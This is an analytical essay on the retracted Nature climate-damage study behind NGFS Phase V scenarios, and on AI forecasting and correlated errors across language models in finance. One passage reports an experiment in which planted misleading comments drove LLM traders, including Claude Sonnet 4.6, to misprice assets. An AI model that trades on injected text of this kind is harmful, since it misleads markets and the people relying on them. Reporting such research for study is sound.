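Kotz and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany estimated how weather had affected economic growth in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years, then projected the effects of future warming. In April 2024, they reported in *Nature* that climate change would lower world income by 19% by mid-century and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. By 2100, the loss would reach 62%, about three times what similar studies had found.

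The NGFS adopted the damage function less than seven months later. The new estimate was so far from the older ones that at least one of them had to be badly wrong, but the gap didn't show which. The new study did have more detailed data.

Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, found a fault in those data. They recalculated the results with one country removed at a time. Removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss from 19% to 6% by mid-century and from 62% to 23% by 2100, while removing any other country made little difference. The data showed Uzbekistan's output falling by almost 90% in 2000, as the Daily Herald reported.

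The apparent fall came from joining two series that didn't match. The figures for 1995–99 came from a source whose values were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences, according to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency.

One country could matter this much because regression, the standard method for such estimates, minimises squared errors. If growth in a typical region varies by about 5 percentage points from year to year, a fall of 90 points is 18 times as large, and its square is 324 times as large. The study estimated a common relationship between weather and growth from all the regions together, so the Uzbek figures also affected the projected losses of France and Brazil.

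### Regions that were not independent

The second problem was that the study treated its regions as more independent than they were. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. He concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty and that, after correction, its results were no longer statistically significant. These data therefore could not rule out an effect of zero, though this does not show that climate change does no damage.

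According to the formula for the effective number of models, twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The margin of error for their average is about 3.7 times as wide as it would be if they were independent. The effect on the study's estimates may have been smaller, because it also depends on how similar the regions' weather was.

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and released a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data and dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources. They also added a control for trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The table combines figures from PIK's questions and answers with those in its *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

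| Estimate for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of world income, central estimate | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The central estimate hardly changed, although removing Uzbekistan from the original analysis had cut it by two-thirds. PIK reports that the revised results are less sensitive to Uzbekistan and stay within the main range of uncertainty without it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the range now starts at 6%, the figure Bearpark and colleagues got by leaving Uzbekistan out.

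Schötz, who also works at PIK, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection. He argued that regions move together because they belong to the same economic zone, however far apart they are. The researchers behind the study replied that correlations fall with distance. Both could be right, because most pairs of distant regions are in different countries, so their average correlation may be low even if it stays high within large countries. Moscow and Vladivostok are over 6,000 km apart, but a Russian recession affects both. If there are many such pairs, even the wider range is too narrow.

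The authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. *Nature* had decided that the changes were too large for a correction, as PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains. The authors plan to submit a new version for peer review.

### The response of the NGFS and supervisors

In August 2025, the NGFS had told users that the study's analysis had been revised "with limited impacts on results". That was accurate for the central estimate, but the uncertainty had grown considerably. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS told users in a longer statement to bear the retraction in mind when applying Phase V, but it did not withdraw the scenarios.

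The retraction affected the estimates of gradual physical damage and everything calculated from them. According to NGFS (2025), that included all of NiGEM's results for physical risk, alone or combined with transition risk. Results for transition risk alone were generally unaffected, and so were the separate short-term scenarios. A bank could therefore keep using Phase V to test the effect of a carbon tax, but not to estimate how warming would affect its borrowers.

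The NGFS promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific advisory committee. In July 2026, it made better scenarios one of three priorities in its strategy for 2026–27. The new scenarios had not appeared on its list of publications by 19 October. Even if the NGFS publishes them on time, the faulty estimates will have been part of the latest long-term set for about two years, including one year after the retraction.

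The committee might also make the choice of damage function more independent. PIK helps to build the NGFS scenarios, according to PreventionWeb's *Newly published climate scenarios for the financial system*, and Leonie Wenz co-wrote both the old damage function and the new one. Few researchers work on the subject, so this overlap isn't evidence of anything improper. But people outside that group might have asked harder questions about an estimate so much higher than earlier ones. Pielke (2025), a critic of the study, claims in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that *Nature* had known of the study's flaws for more than 18 months. If so, doubts existed before the NGFS adopted the function, though the NGFS may not have known of them.

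The Bank of England (2026) reported that UK banks could face climate-related credit losses over the coming years, particularly from transition risks. In the speech *Climate change and monetary policy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, cited a different damage estimate, which implies that world output per person would be over 20% higher today if there had been no warming between 1960 and 2019. This estimate also depends heavily on persistence, because it comes from a loss of only 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

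### "Not forecasts"

In its statement on the retraction, the NGFS stressed that its scenarios illustrate plausible pathways and "are not forecasts". It attaches no probabilities to them. It also says banks remain responsible for their own risk management, and it accepts no liability for how anyone uses the scenarios.

This defence is sound for the choice of policy. A scenario in which every country reaches net zero by 2050 isn't wrong if some of them don't, just as Report 9's projection for an uncontrolled epidemic didn't become wrong when Britain acted. But the retraction concerned the damage function, which describes how the economy responds to a given amount of warming and can be wrong whichever policy governments choose.

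Many users also can't easily take on the responsibility that the NGFS assigns to them. A small supervisor that adopts the scenarios because it can't afford to build its own probably can't afford to check economic data for 1,600 regions either.

### The case for common scenarios

Common scenarios save small supervisors this cost and make banks easier to compare. If one bank expects to lose 2% of its loans and another 4%, a supervisor who let each choose its own scenario can't tell whether the second bank has riskier loans or just a harsher scenario. With a common scenario, more of the difference must come from the loans. Banks also have less room to choose a scenario that makes them look safe, the way some arrangers of CDOs chose assets that suited the rating models.

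Comparisons between banks can still be valid when the scenario is wrong. If an error in the damage function triples every bank's losses, the total is far too high, but the banks' order stays the same. A common scenario is therefore more reliable for finding the weakest banks than for deciding how much capital they all need, provided the error affects all banks in proportion. But in the revised study, poor regions suffer even more, relative to rich ones, than in the original, so the correction could change how a bank that lends in poor countries compares with others.

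Openness is a further advantage. Kotz and colleagues published their data, and outsiders found the mistake within 16 months, long before 2050. If each bank had used its own confidential damage function, outsiders could not have run the same test, and some functions would probably have contained errors that nobody ever found. Supervisors face a related choice when they decide whether to disclose their own stress-test models.

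Central banks that use the same scenarios can all miss the same risks. The NGFS uses several integrated assessment models, but this gives little protection if all their results pass through one damage function. Suppose the damage function contributes 90% of the error variance in the final loss and the emissions model 10%. Averaging three emissions models with independent errors would then cut the total variance by only 7%. Averaging three damage functions would cut it by 60% if their errors were independent, or by 30% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

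Common scenarios could also lead banks to act alike, for example by all cutting lending at once to a region where the scenarios project large losses. There is no sign that Phase V had this effect, and no bank seems to have failed because of it. For now, Phase V is an example of a shared error that critics caught early rather than of correlated failure.

The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks use a pool of damage projections instead of a single study. One common method leaves out deaths from climate change and sea-level rise, while another leaves out deaths from wildfire smoke and effects on growth. Using both would show a bank how much the choice of method matters. However, the pooled studies would provide less independent evidence than their number suggests if they use the same economic data. Climate projections also come from related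 models, as the models' genealogies show.

### Do the scenarios understate physical risk?

Critics of Kotz and colleagues thought the study overstated either the damage or the certainty of its findings. Other critics think even the Phase V estimates are too low. The NGFS acknowledges that the estimates omit sea-level rise and tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the collapse of an ice sheet becomes hard to stop. The estimates also omit future adaptation, such as sea walls and new crops, and this omission would make them too high.

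In February 2026, the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker published a report drawing on the opinions of 68 climate scientists. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, said that economic models "systematically underestimate climate damages" because they assume the future will behave like the past, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026). The report advises the NGFS to publish ranges, such as a loss of 44–88% at 3°C, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*. The low end is well above the 30% in Phase V.

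The general criticism is strong. Banks that estimated VaR from calm years made a similar mistake before 2007, and no economist has data from a world 3°C warmer. Some older damage estimates had an even weaker basis, because they compared hot and cold places at a single time. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that such comparisons are irrelevant to what happens when the whole world warms, partly because trade now evens out regional differences in ways that may not last. Kotz and colleagues avoided this problem by studying how growth responded to weather changes over time, but still had to extrapolate from past weather to a much hotter climate.

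The range of 44–88% deserves less confidence because it relies on the judgement of 68 climate scientists who have read the same research, so their estimates are not fully independent. They also know more about the physical climate than about how economies adapt. Still, newer studies give their view some support. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* reports that an October 2026 review of climate science found the economic damage from carbon emissions could be up to four times as high as earlier estimates.

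The omissions may not offset errors like the one in Uzbekistan's data, because a flood that ruins one coastal city would affect different banks from a faulty growth figure that raises projected losses everywhere. Wide ranges are hard to use for a supervisor who has to set one capital requirement, which may be why a single damage function was attractive. But with little extra work, a bank can rerun its stress test with a low and a high damage function to see which of its loans are safe under both.

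## Institutions begin to forecast with language models, 2023 to 2026

Small supervisors share climate scenarios because they can't afford to build their own, and language models offer a similar saving on almost any subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a leading general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold that takes it through a long research process. The blog's author asked one, from a startup called FutureSearch, how likely the US rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. It read 16 websites in the first two minutes and answered 7% after five. A team of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

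### Accuracy against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters in a continuing test called ForecastBench. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and half come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events. The institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to produce the final answer.

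The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The newer systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but this objection seems fair.

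ForecastBench also shows its forecasters, including the superforecasters, a market price for each question from a prediction platform, taken ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), calculates what a forecaster would score by copying that price. The scores below are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty, so 100 is perfect.

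| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it once Dominus adjusted for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

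If many AI forecasters rely on the same market price, their users will share its errors whichever language model they choose. In 77 of 531 sets of forecasts, the correlation with the market price was above 0.95. This doesn't prove copying, because half the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. But a bank's own questions often have no market price. Without one, the baseline models did little better than forecasting 50% every time. The specialised systems have tools that these models lacked and should do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

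Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus have produced results similar to ForecastBench's. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that professional forecasters still narrowly beat them. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, so some may not have tried very hard.

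One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is weaker evidence than a tournament result, because traders who lose money rarely announce it.

The best specialised systems are therefore probably about as accurate as the best people on questions of this type, but many institutions need other kinds of forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) finds no established advantage for language models over specialised models on numerical series, such as daily returns or electricity demand. It cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy the same or improved it. A bank has little reason yet to replace its VaR model with a language model. Language models are more promising when the news arrives as text, such as a policy announcement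 that has not yet affected the figures.

Stress tests need conditional forecasts, such as how many borrowers would default if house prices fell by a fifth. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

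### Who uses them, and whose models they use

Most of the evidence that institutions use these forecasts comes from the companies that sell them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. A co-founder of another startup, Mantic, says some customers already use its system when making trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. These claims are plausible, but they don't include how many customers there are or how much the forecasts affect what those customers do.

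Central banks have begun to experiment with AI forecasting. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026), an ECB working paper introduces SPOT, an indicator that uses AI to read millions of news reports and estimate the probability and severity of events that could trigger a financial crisis. SPOT is a research project, and there is no sign that the ECB bases decisions on it.

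Surveys of AI use give much larger numbers, but they rarely separate forecasting from other work. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives figures showing that 13% of EU companies outside finance reported using some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. Those figures include companies that use a chatbot to answer complaints as well as companies that use one to predict sales. *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*, from Digital Watch, lists fraud detection, marketing, chatbots and credit scoring as particular uses of AI in banks. Credit scoring forecasts whether a borrower will repay, but it doesn't require a language model. The machine-learning programs that already account for an estimated 60–70% of US share trading don't require one either.

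There seems to be no public count of the model suppliers behind these forecasts. The number of forecasting companies is a poor guide to that number, because a bank that buys from FutureSearch and an insurer that buys from Mantic could both receive forecasts based on the same model. Some companies try to make their forecasts different. Mantic gives its system paywalled data, and Torchcast combines commercial models with ones it trained itself.

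The Hindustan Times reports that the best forecasting systems combine language models from different firms. This makes each system less dependent on one supplier, but it could make the systems more alike if they all combine the same few models.

Institutions that use the same model might still produce different forecasts if their scaffolds differ. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which covered 39 bot makers, concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference than models once everyone uses a leading model. But in the spring tournament, eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools and had similar scores, so not every part of the scaffold matters. The bots could still have missed different questions, so comparing their errors would be more informative than comparing their scores.

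### Outages, similar judgements and similar trades

Official warnings about AI in finance often join three risks that need different remedies.

| Risk | Example | Would a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's outage or breach | Fifty banks lose their forecasts for a day | Yes, if it doesn't depend on the same computers |
| Similar judgements | Fifty banks underestimate the same recession | Only if its model makes different errors |
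| Similar trades | Fifty banks sell the same bonds | Only if its forecasts lead some banks to act differently |

The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, is mainly about the first of these. It warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" and treats this, along with cyber threats, as an operational risk. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that around a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-zone banks between January 2025 and September 2026 began with outside providers. That figure covers all kinds of technology, not just AI. The ECB also thinks large providers can make banks safer, because these providers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cybersecurity.

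Regulators have more power over supplier outages than over institutions making similar forecasts. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* explains that EU rules set requirements for managing technology suppliers, and that British regulators can directly oversee a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. A bank could meet such requirements with a backup model that makes the same mistakes as its main one. An attacker can also cause shared errors by altering a supplier's forecasts without shutting the service down.

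Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI as its most important danger, followed by the small number of providers and then the similarity of models. No crisis has yet tested this ranking, so it rests on judgement.

Two dangers lower on their list resemble those of the VaR models in 2007. People may trust AI too much after it performs well in good times, and AI may be unreliable in rare events because it depends on past data. Among other measures, they propose stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move, and labels that disclose the use of AI in financial products. Circuit breakers can slow simultaneous selling, whatever its cause, but they do not improve the forecasts. Labels would reveal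 more about shared models if they named the model.

An older ECB article, quoted in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, warns that markets could become distorted if many institutions use AI to allocate assets and rely on a few providers. This would require the providers' models to give similar advice and customers to respond to it in similar ways. A fund that is told oil prices will probably rise may buy oil shares if it has none, but do nothing if it already has plenty.

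### Experiments with simulated investors

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes the Federal Reserve experiment in which language models herded less than finance professionals. Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models, all now old. The models rarely disregarded their own clues, and when they did, they traded against the market trend. They relied too heavily on those clues, because other investors' trades can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the models followed other investors when doing so was profitable, though still not readily. A bank that tuned a model for profit might therefore bring back some herding.

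In another, more worrying test, Hansen and Lee presented the clues as coloured signals. The models did well when green meant that an asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably wasn't, but they made very few rational decisions when the colours were swapped. The models had apparently absorbed the usual human associations with these colours, and models trained on similar text could all make this kind of mistake without copying one another. The main experiment can't detect this problem because it tests only whether investors ignore their own clues. Hansen and Lee say that they did not study the effects of many firms using similar models.

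*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin on the ECB's website, reports a simulation of a mutual fund whose investors must decide whether to sell their shares back to it. The fund survives if the economy is strong enough, even if everyone sells, and fails if the economy is weak enough, even if everyone stays. In between, it survives only if enough investors stay, so each investor has to guess what the others will do.

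Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. These investors all sold, even when the economy was strong. Suppose that selling always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults. Staying therefore pays $1.80 on average. But an investor that gives half the weight to its latest result will cut its estimate from $2 to $0.50 after two defaults in a row. It then sells every time, so it never learns that staying usually pays better. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect.

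In the basic experiment, language models never sold when the economy was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, some sold and some stayed, although the models were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and nothing in the prompt favoured one. Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee the same action. However, when each model also received its own imprecise information about the economy, their beliefs converged and they acted alike. Real investors usually have some such information, so they may act together more often than the basic experiment suggests.

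*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tests what happens when the shared information is wrong. Seven language models first made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more alike among more capable models, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging any number of the models could remove only about half the variance, roughly what averaging two independent models would remove. The link with capability is less certain than its statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, and one unusual model would affect six pairs.

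The researchers then built markets in which one kind of language model traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. When the models were given an accurate estimate of the asset's value, prices tracked that value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. If the price was $100 and the true value had risen to $120, a model that adjusted for the comments would value the asset at $92–96 and sell. With only language models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

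This was a harsh test, because the comments told the models to trade on the lower value and no other comment contradicted them. Human traders might have done badly too, but the experiment included none for comparison. It still shows that models can make a market less accurate when they all receive the same bad information, even if they make it more accurate when their information is good.

Shared forecasts may also lead to shared trades more quickly among AI traders than among people. People's expectations have a surprisingly weak effect on what they buy, perhaps because of inertia or trading costs. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which simulates a market of only AI traders, finds a stronger effect among them. It suggests that regulators could stabilise such markets by adding "cognitive guardrails" to the traders' prompts. That might work, but identical guardrails would give the traders another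 shared assumption.

Market rules can also break up an initial agreement. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that used language models to choose among 20 road-freight carriers each day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 chose the same carrier. That choice may have been reasonable, since in one of the simulated markets a single carrier combined a low price with high reliability. But 38 average loads weigh about 600 tons, and no carrier could handle more than 70 tons a day.

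Most of those loads had to go elsewhere, and the popular carrier raised its price. Each day, a carrier's price rose by 10% of the ratio of its excess demand to its capacity, up to a cap, so a carrier with requests for three times its capacity charged 20% more the next day. The models responded by trying cheaper carriers, including some with no customer ratings, and demand spread out. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third. Dividing the companies among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect, which suggests that models from different suppliers can make much the same judgements.

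Financial markets may not correct themselves as easily. A crowded carrier becomes more expensive, which drives customers away, but when many investors sell at once, they can trigger more selling through VaR limits. Telling investors how crowded a trade is might help, as showing spare capacity did, but banks and hedge funds would first have to disclose their positions.

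## Whether language models make the same forecasting errors, 2024 to 2026

The companies in the freight experiment made similar choices even when their models came from different suppliers. Similar choices can all be good, so this doesn't show that competing models make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice tests. A few researchers have compared forecasts of real events, but their results are harder to interpret.

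### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared models on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. HELM's questions have four options, and most of Hugging Face's have ten.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
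| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points.

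Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy. If this holds for forecasting, a bank that buys the best model from each of three companies may find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

Some of the answers counted as shared mistakes were probably correct. Bradley examined 160 questions that all 37 models in one comparison got wrong. If the models had guessed randomly, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between that figure and 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more 36 of them did. Bradley attributes such agreement to flaws in the test, so the answer key was probably wrong on these questions.

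Bad answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the similarity. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key to their estimation problems and found possible errors in 5.5% of the problems. Removing those problems changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

### Hard questions or similar models?

A more serious objection is that some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models each answer 99% of easy questions and 61% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model is 80% accurate overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they have a correlation of 0.23 across the whole test, because both models make most of their errors on the hard questions.

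*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines how much this matters. Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study, and Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture. The paper uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. It applies the method to each answer option separately, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as hard to reject.

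After this adjustment, the correlations between models on both leaderboards shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This could mean that the models are much less alike than Kim and Goel's results suggest.

But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false fact, they will all get the question wrong, and the method will rate it as very hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The correlations between these models almost vanished, although the models probably have much in common. The correlations returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right for HELM.

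When two banks fail on the same question, the damage is the same whether the question is hard only for language models or for everyone, but the banks' options differ. If it is hard only for language models, a human forecaster or a statistical model might get it right. Otherwise, the banks will have to prepare for being wrong.

### A copula for language models

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) represent the effect of question difficulty with the Gaussian copula, the formula that rating agencies used for joint defaults. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question corresponds to a default, and a factor U that affects every model corresponds to the state of the economy. U is low when the question is hard. Each model's score is √ρ × U plus a term for its own luck, and the model answers wrongly if its score falls below N⁻¹(e). Here e is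 the model's error rate and N is again the normal distribution function.

If a very large number of equally accurate models vote, their individual luck cancels out. The majority is then wrong whenever √ρ × U is below N⁻¹(e), which gives

error rate of the majority = N[N⁻¹(e) / √ρ]

No other way of combining the votes can do better under these assumptions. Here are the results for models that are each wrong 20% of the time.

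| Copula correlation ρ | Correlation between two models' errors | Error rate of an unlimited number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 17% |

Even a fairly low correlation between errors leaves a substantial error rate that adding more models can't reduce. An ordinary error correlation should not be used as ρ in the copula formula, because the table shows that a measured correlation of 0.29 corresponds to a ρ of 0.5.

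Turkmen and colleagues report that the Gaussian copula fits the errors of real models well. They tested it on medical exam questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, so their result is weak evidence about forecasts of rare events. Because the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, it could fit errors on ordinary questions and still understate the chance that nearly every model misses a financial crisis.

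### Errors in forecasts of real events

Spiro directly measured the correlation between models' forecasting errors, which was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet and about 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro with each of the other two. The average of 0.77 is probably higher than we would expect just from the models forecasting the same outcomes.

The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models could have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence. Removing the flagged questions, 27% of the total, left the average correlation at 0.78. The filter is crude because it discards questions that were simply easy and misses any answer that only one model had learned. The models had no search tools, unlike most forecasting systems that companies now sell.

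Newer models show a similar pattern. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to four Claude models and two older Qwen models, again without search. They correlated the models' squared errors, which don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The average correlation was 0.42 for events resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

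The rise probably reflects a lack of information. The models may have drawn on different facts about the earlier events, but they all had to guess cautiously about the later ones. Suppose two models have no information about any particular question and always answer 30%. Their squared errors are both 0.09 when the event doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does, so the correlation is 1, even though neither model is relying on false information. The Claude models were not far from having this little information. Their Brier scores on the later events were 0.183–0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the average frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216.

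Li and colleagues' division by date is also imperfect. They list January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, so the model could have learned the results of some of the events they classified as later. Because four of the six models came from one company, the average is weak evidence of whether competing companies' models are independent.

No published study seems to have measured error correlations for models released since September 2026. If more capable models make more similar mistakes, the newest models' mistakes may be more alike than those of GPT-4o and its rivals, though there should also be fewer of them. Jo and colleagues' objection about difficulty also applies to the evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

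### When agreement is a good sign

Searching for current information should make forecasts more accurate, but it may also make them more alike. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Before each match, the models gave probabilities of a win, draw or loss, both with and without web search.

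The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. An equal-weighted average of all seven models' probabilities improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, on a scale from 0 to 2.

These two results are largely the same finding. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the gain from averaging equals the disagreement between the forecasts, so it would have been 0.0047 whichever teams had won. Neither result shows whether the models were wrong. If a team has a 70% chance of winning, two excellent forecasters will both say 70%, and averaging their forecasts will gain nothing because neither has made a mistake.

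Detecting shared errors also requires knowing how accurate the forecasts were. In the forecasts made with search two hours before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for bookmakers' closing odds. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from correct knowledge of which teams were stronger. According to Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Jeddi and colleagues (2026) similarly found that more accurate language models agree more with the combined forecasts of people.

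The models still shared some error. Forecasts made a day before the matches, with and without search, had an average Brier score of 0.524 across the seven models. If the bookmakers' odds were the best possible forecasts, about 0.026 of that was avoidable. Averaging the models' forecasts removed about a fifth of the avoidable part, whereas it would have removed six-sevenths if their avoidable errors had been independent. This is only a rough estimate, because the closing odds had more recent information and luck could have a large effect over 104 matches. But it suggests that the models' avoidable errors were small and mostly common to all seven.

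The three main figures for forecasts measure different things, so a reader can't rank the models' independence by comparing them.

| Study | What the researchers correlated | Result | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Errors | 0.77 | No |
| Li and colleagues | Squared errors, later events | 0.62 | No |
| Schröder and colleagues | Forecasts | 0.943 | With and without |

### Models that still differ

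Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested whether it matters which models a forecaster combines, using 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used four general models and an open model that they had fine-tuned on forecasting questions, all within the same scaffold. They then scored all 101 ways to combine five forecasts from these models, with no more than three from any one model.

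The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The researchers measured how replaceable each model was by comparing this team with the best team that excluded that model. On their scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100.

| Model left out | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | about 0.6 |
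| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five models, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that the team could drop either one.

These differences are small enough to depend on a few questions. The score for a forecast is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If leaving out Grok lowered p from 30% to 10% on just one question, the team's score on that question would fall by 158 points, and its average over all 113 questions would fall by 1.4. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so another set of questions might favour a different model. They also measured differences between forecasts rather than between errors, although a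 model that differed only by being wrong would not have improved the team.

Peng and colleagues divided 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 comparisons, some of them overlapping, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the 16, some pair of weaker forecasters, combined using weights learned from other questions, did at least as well as the strongest forecaster. In all 16, the best such pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score.

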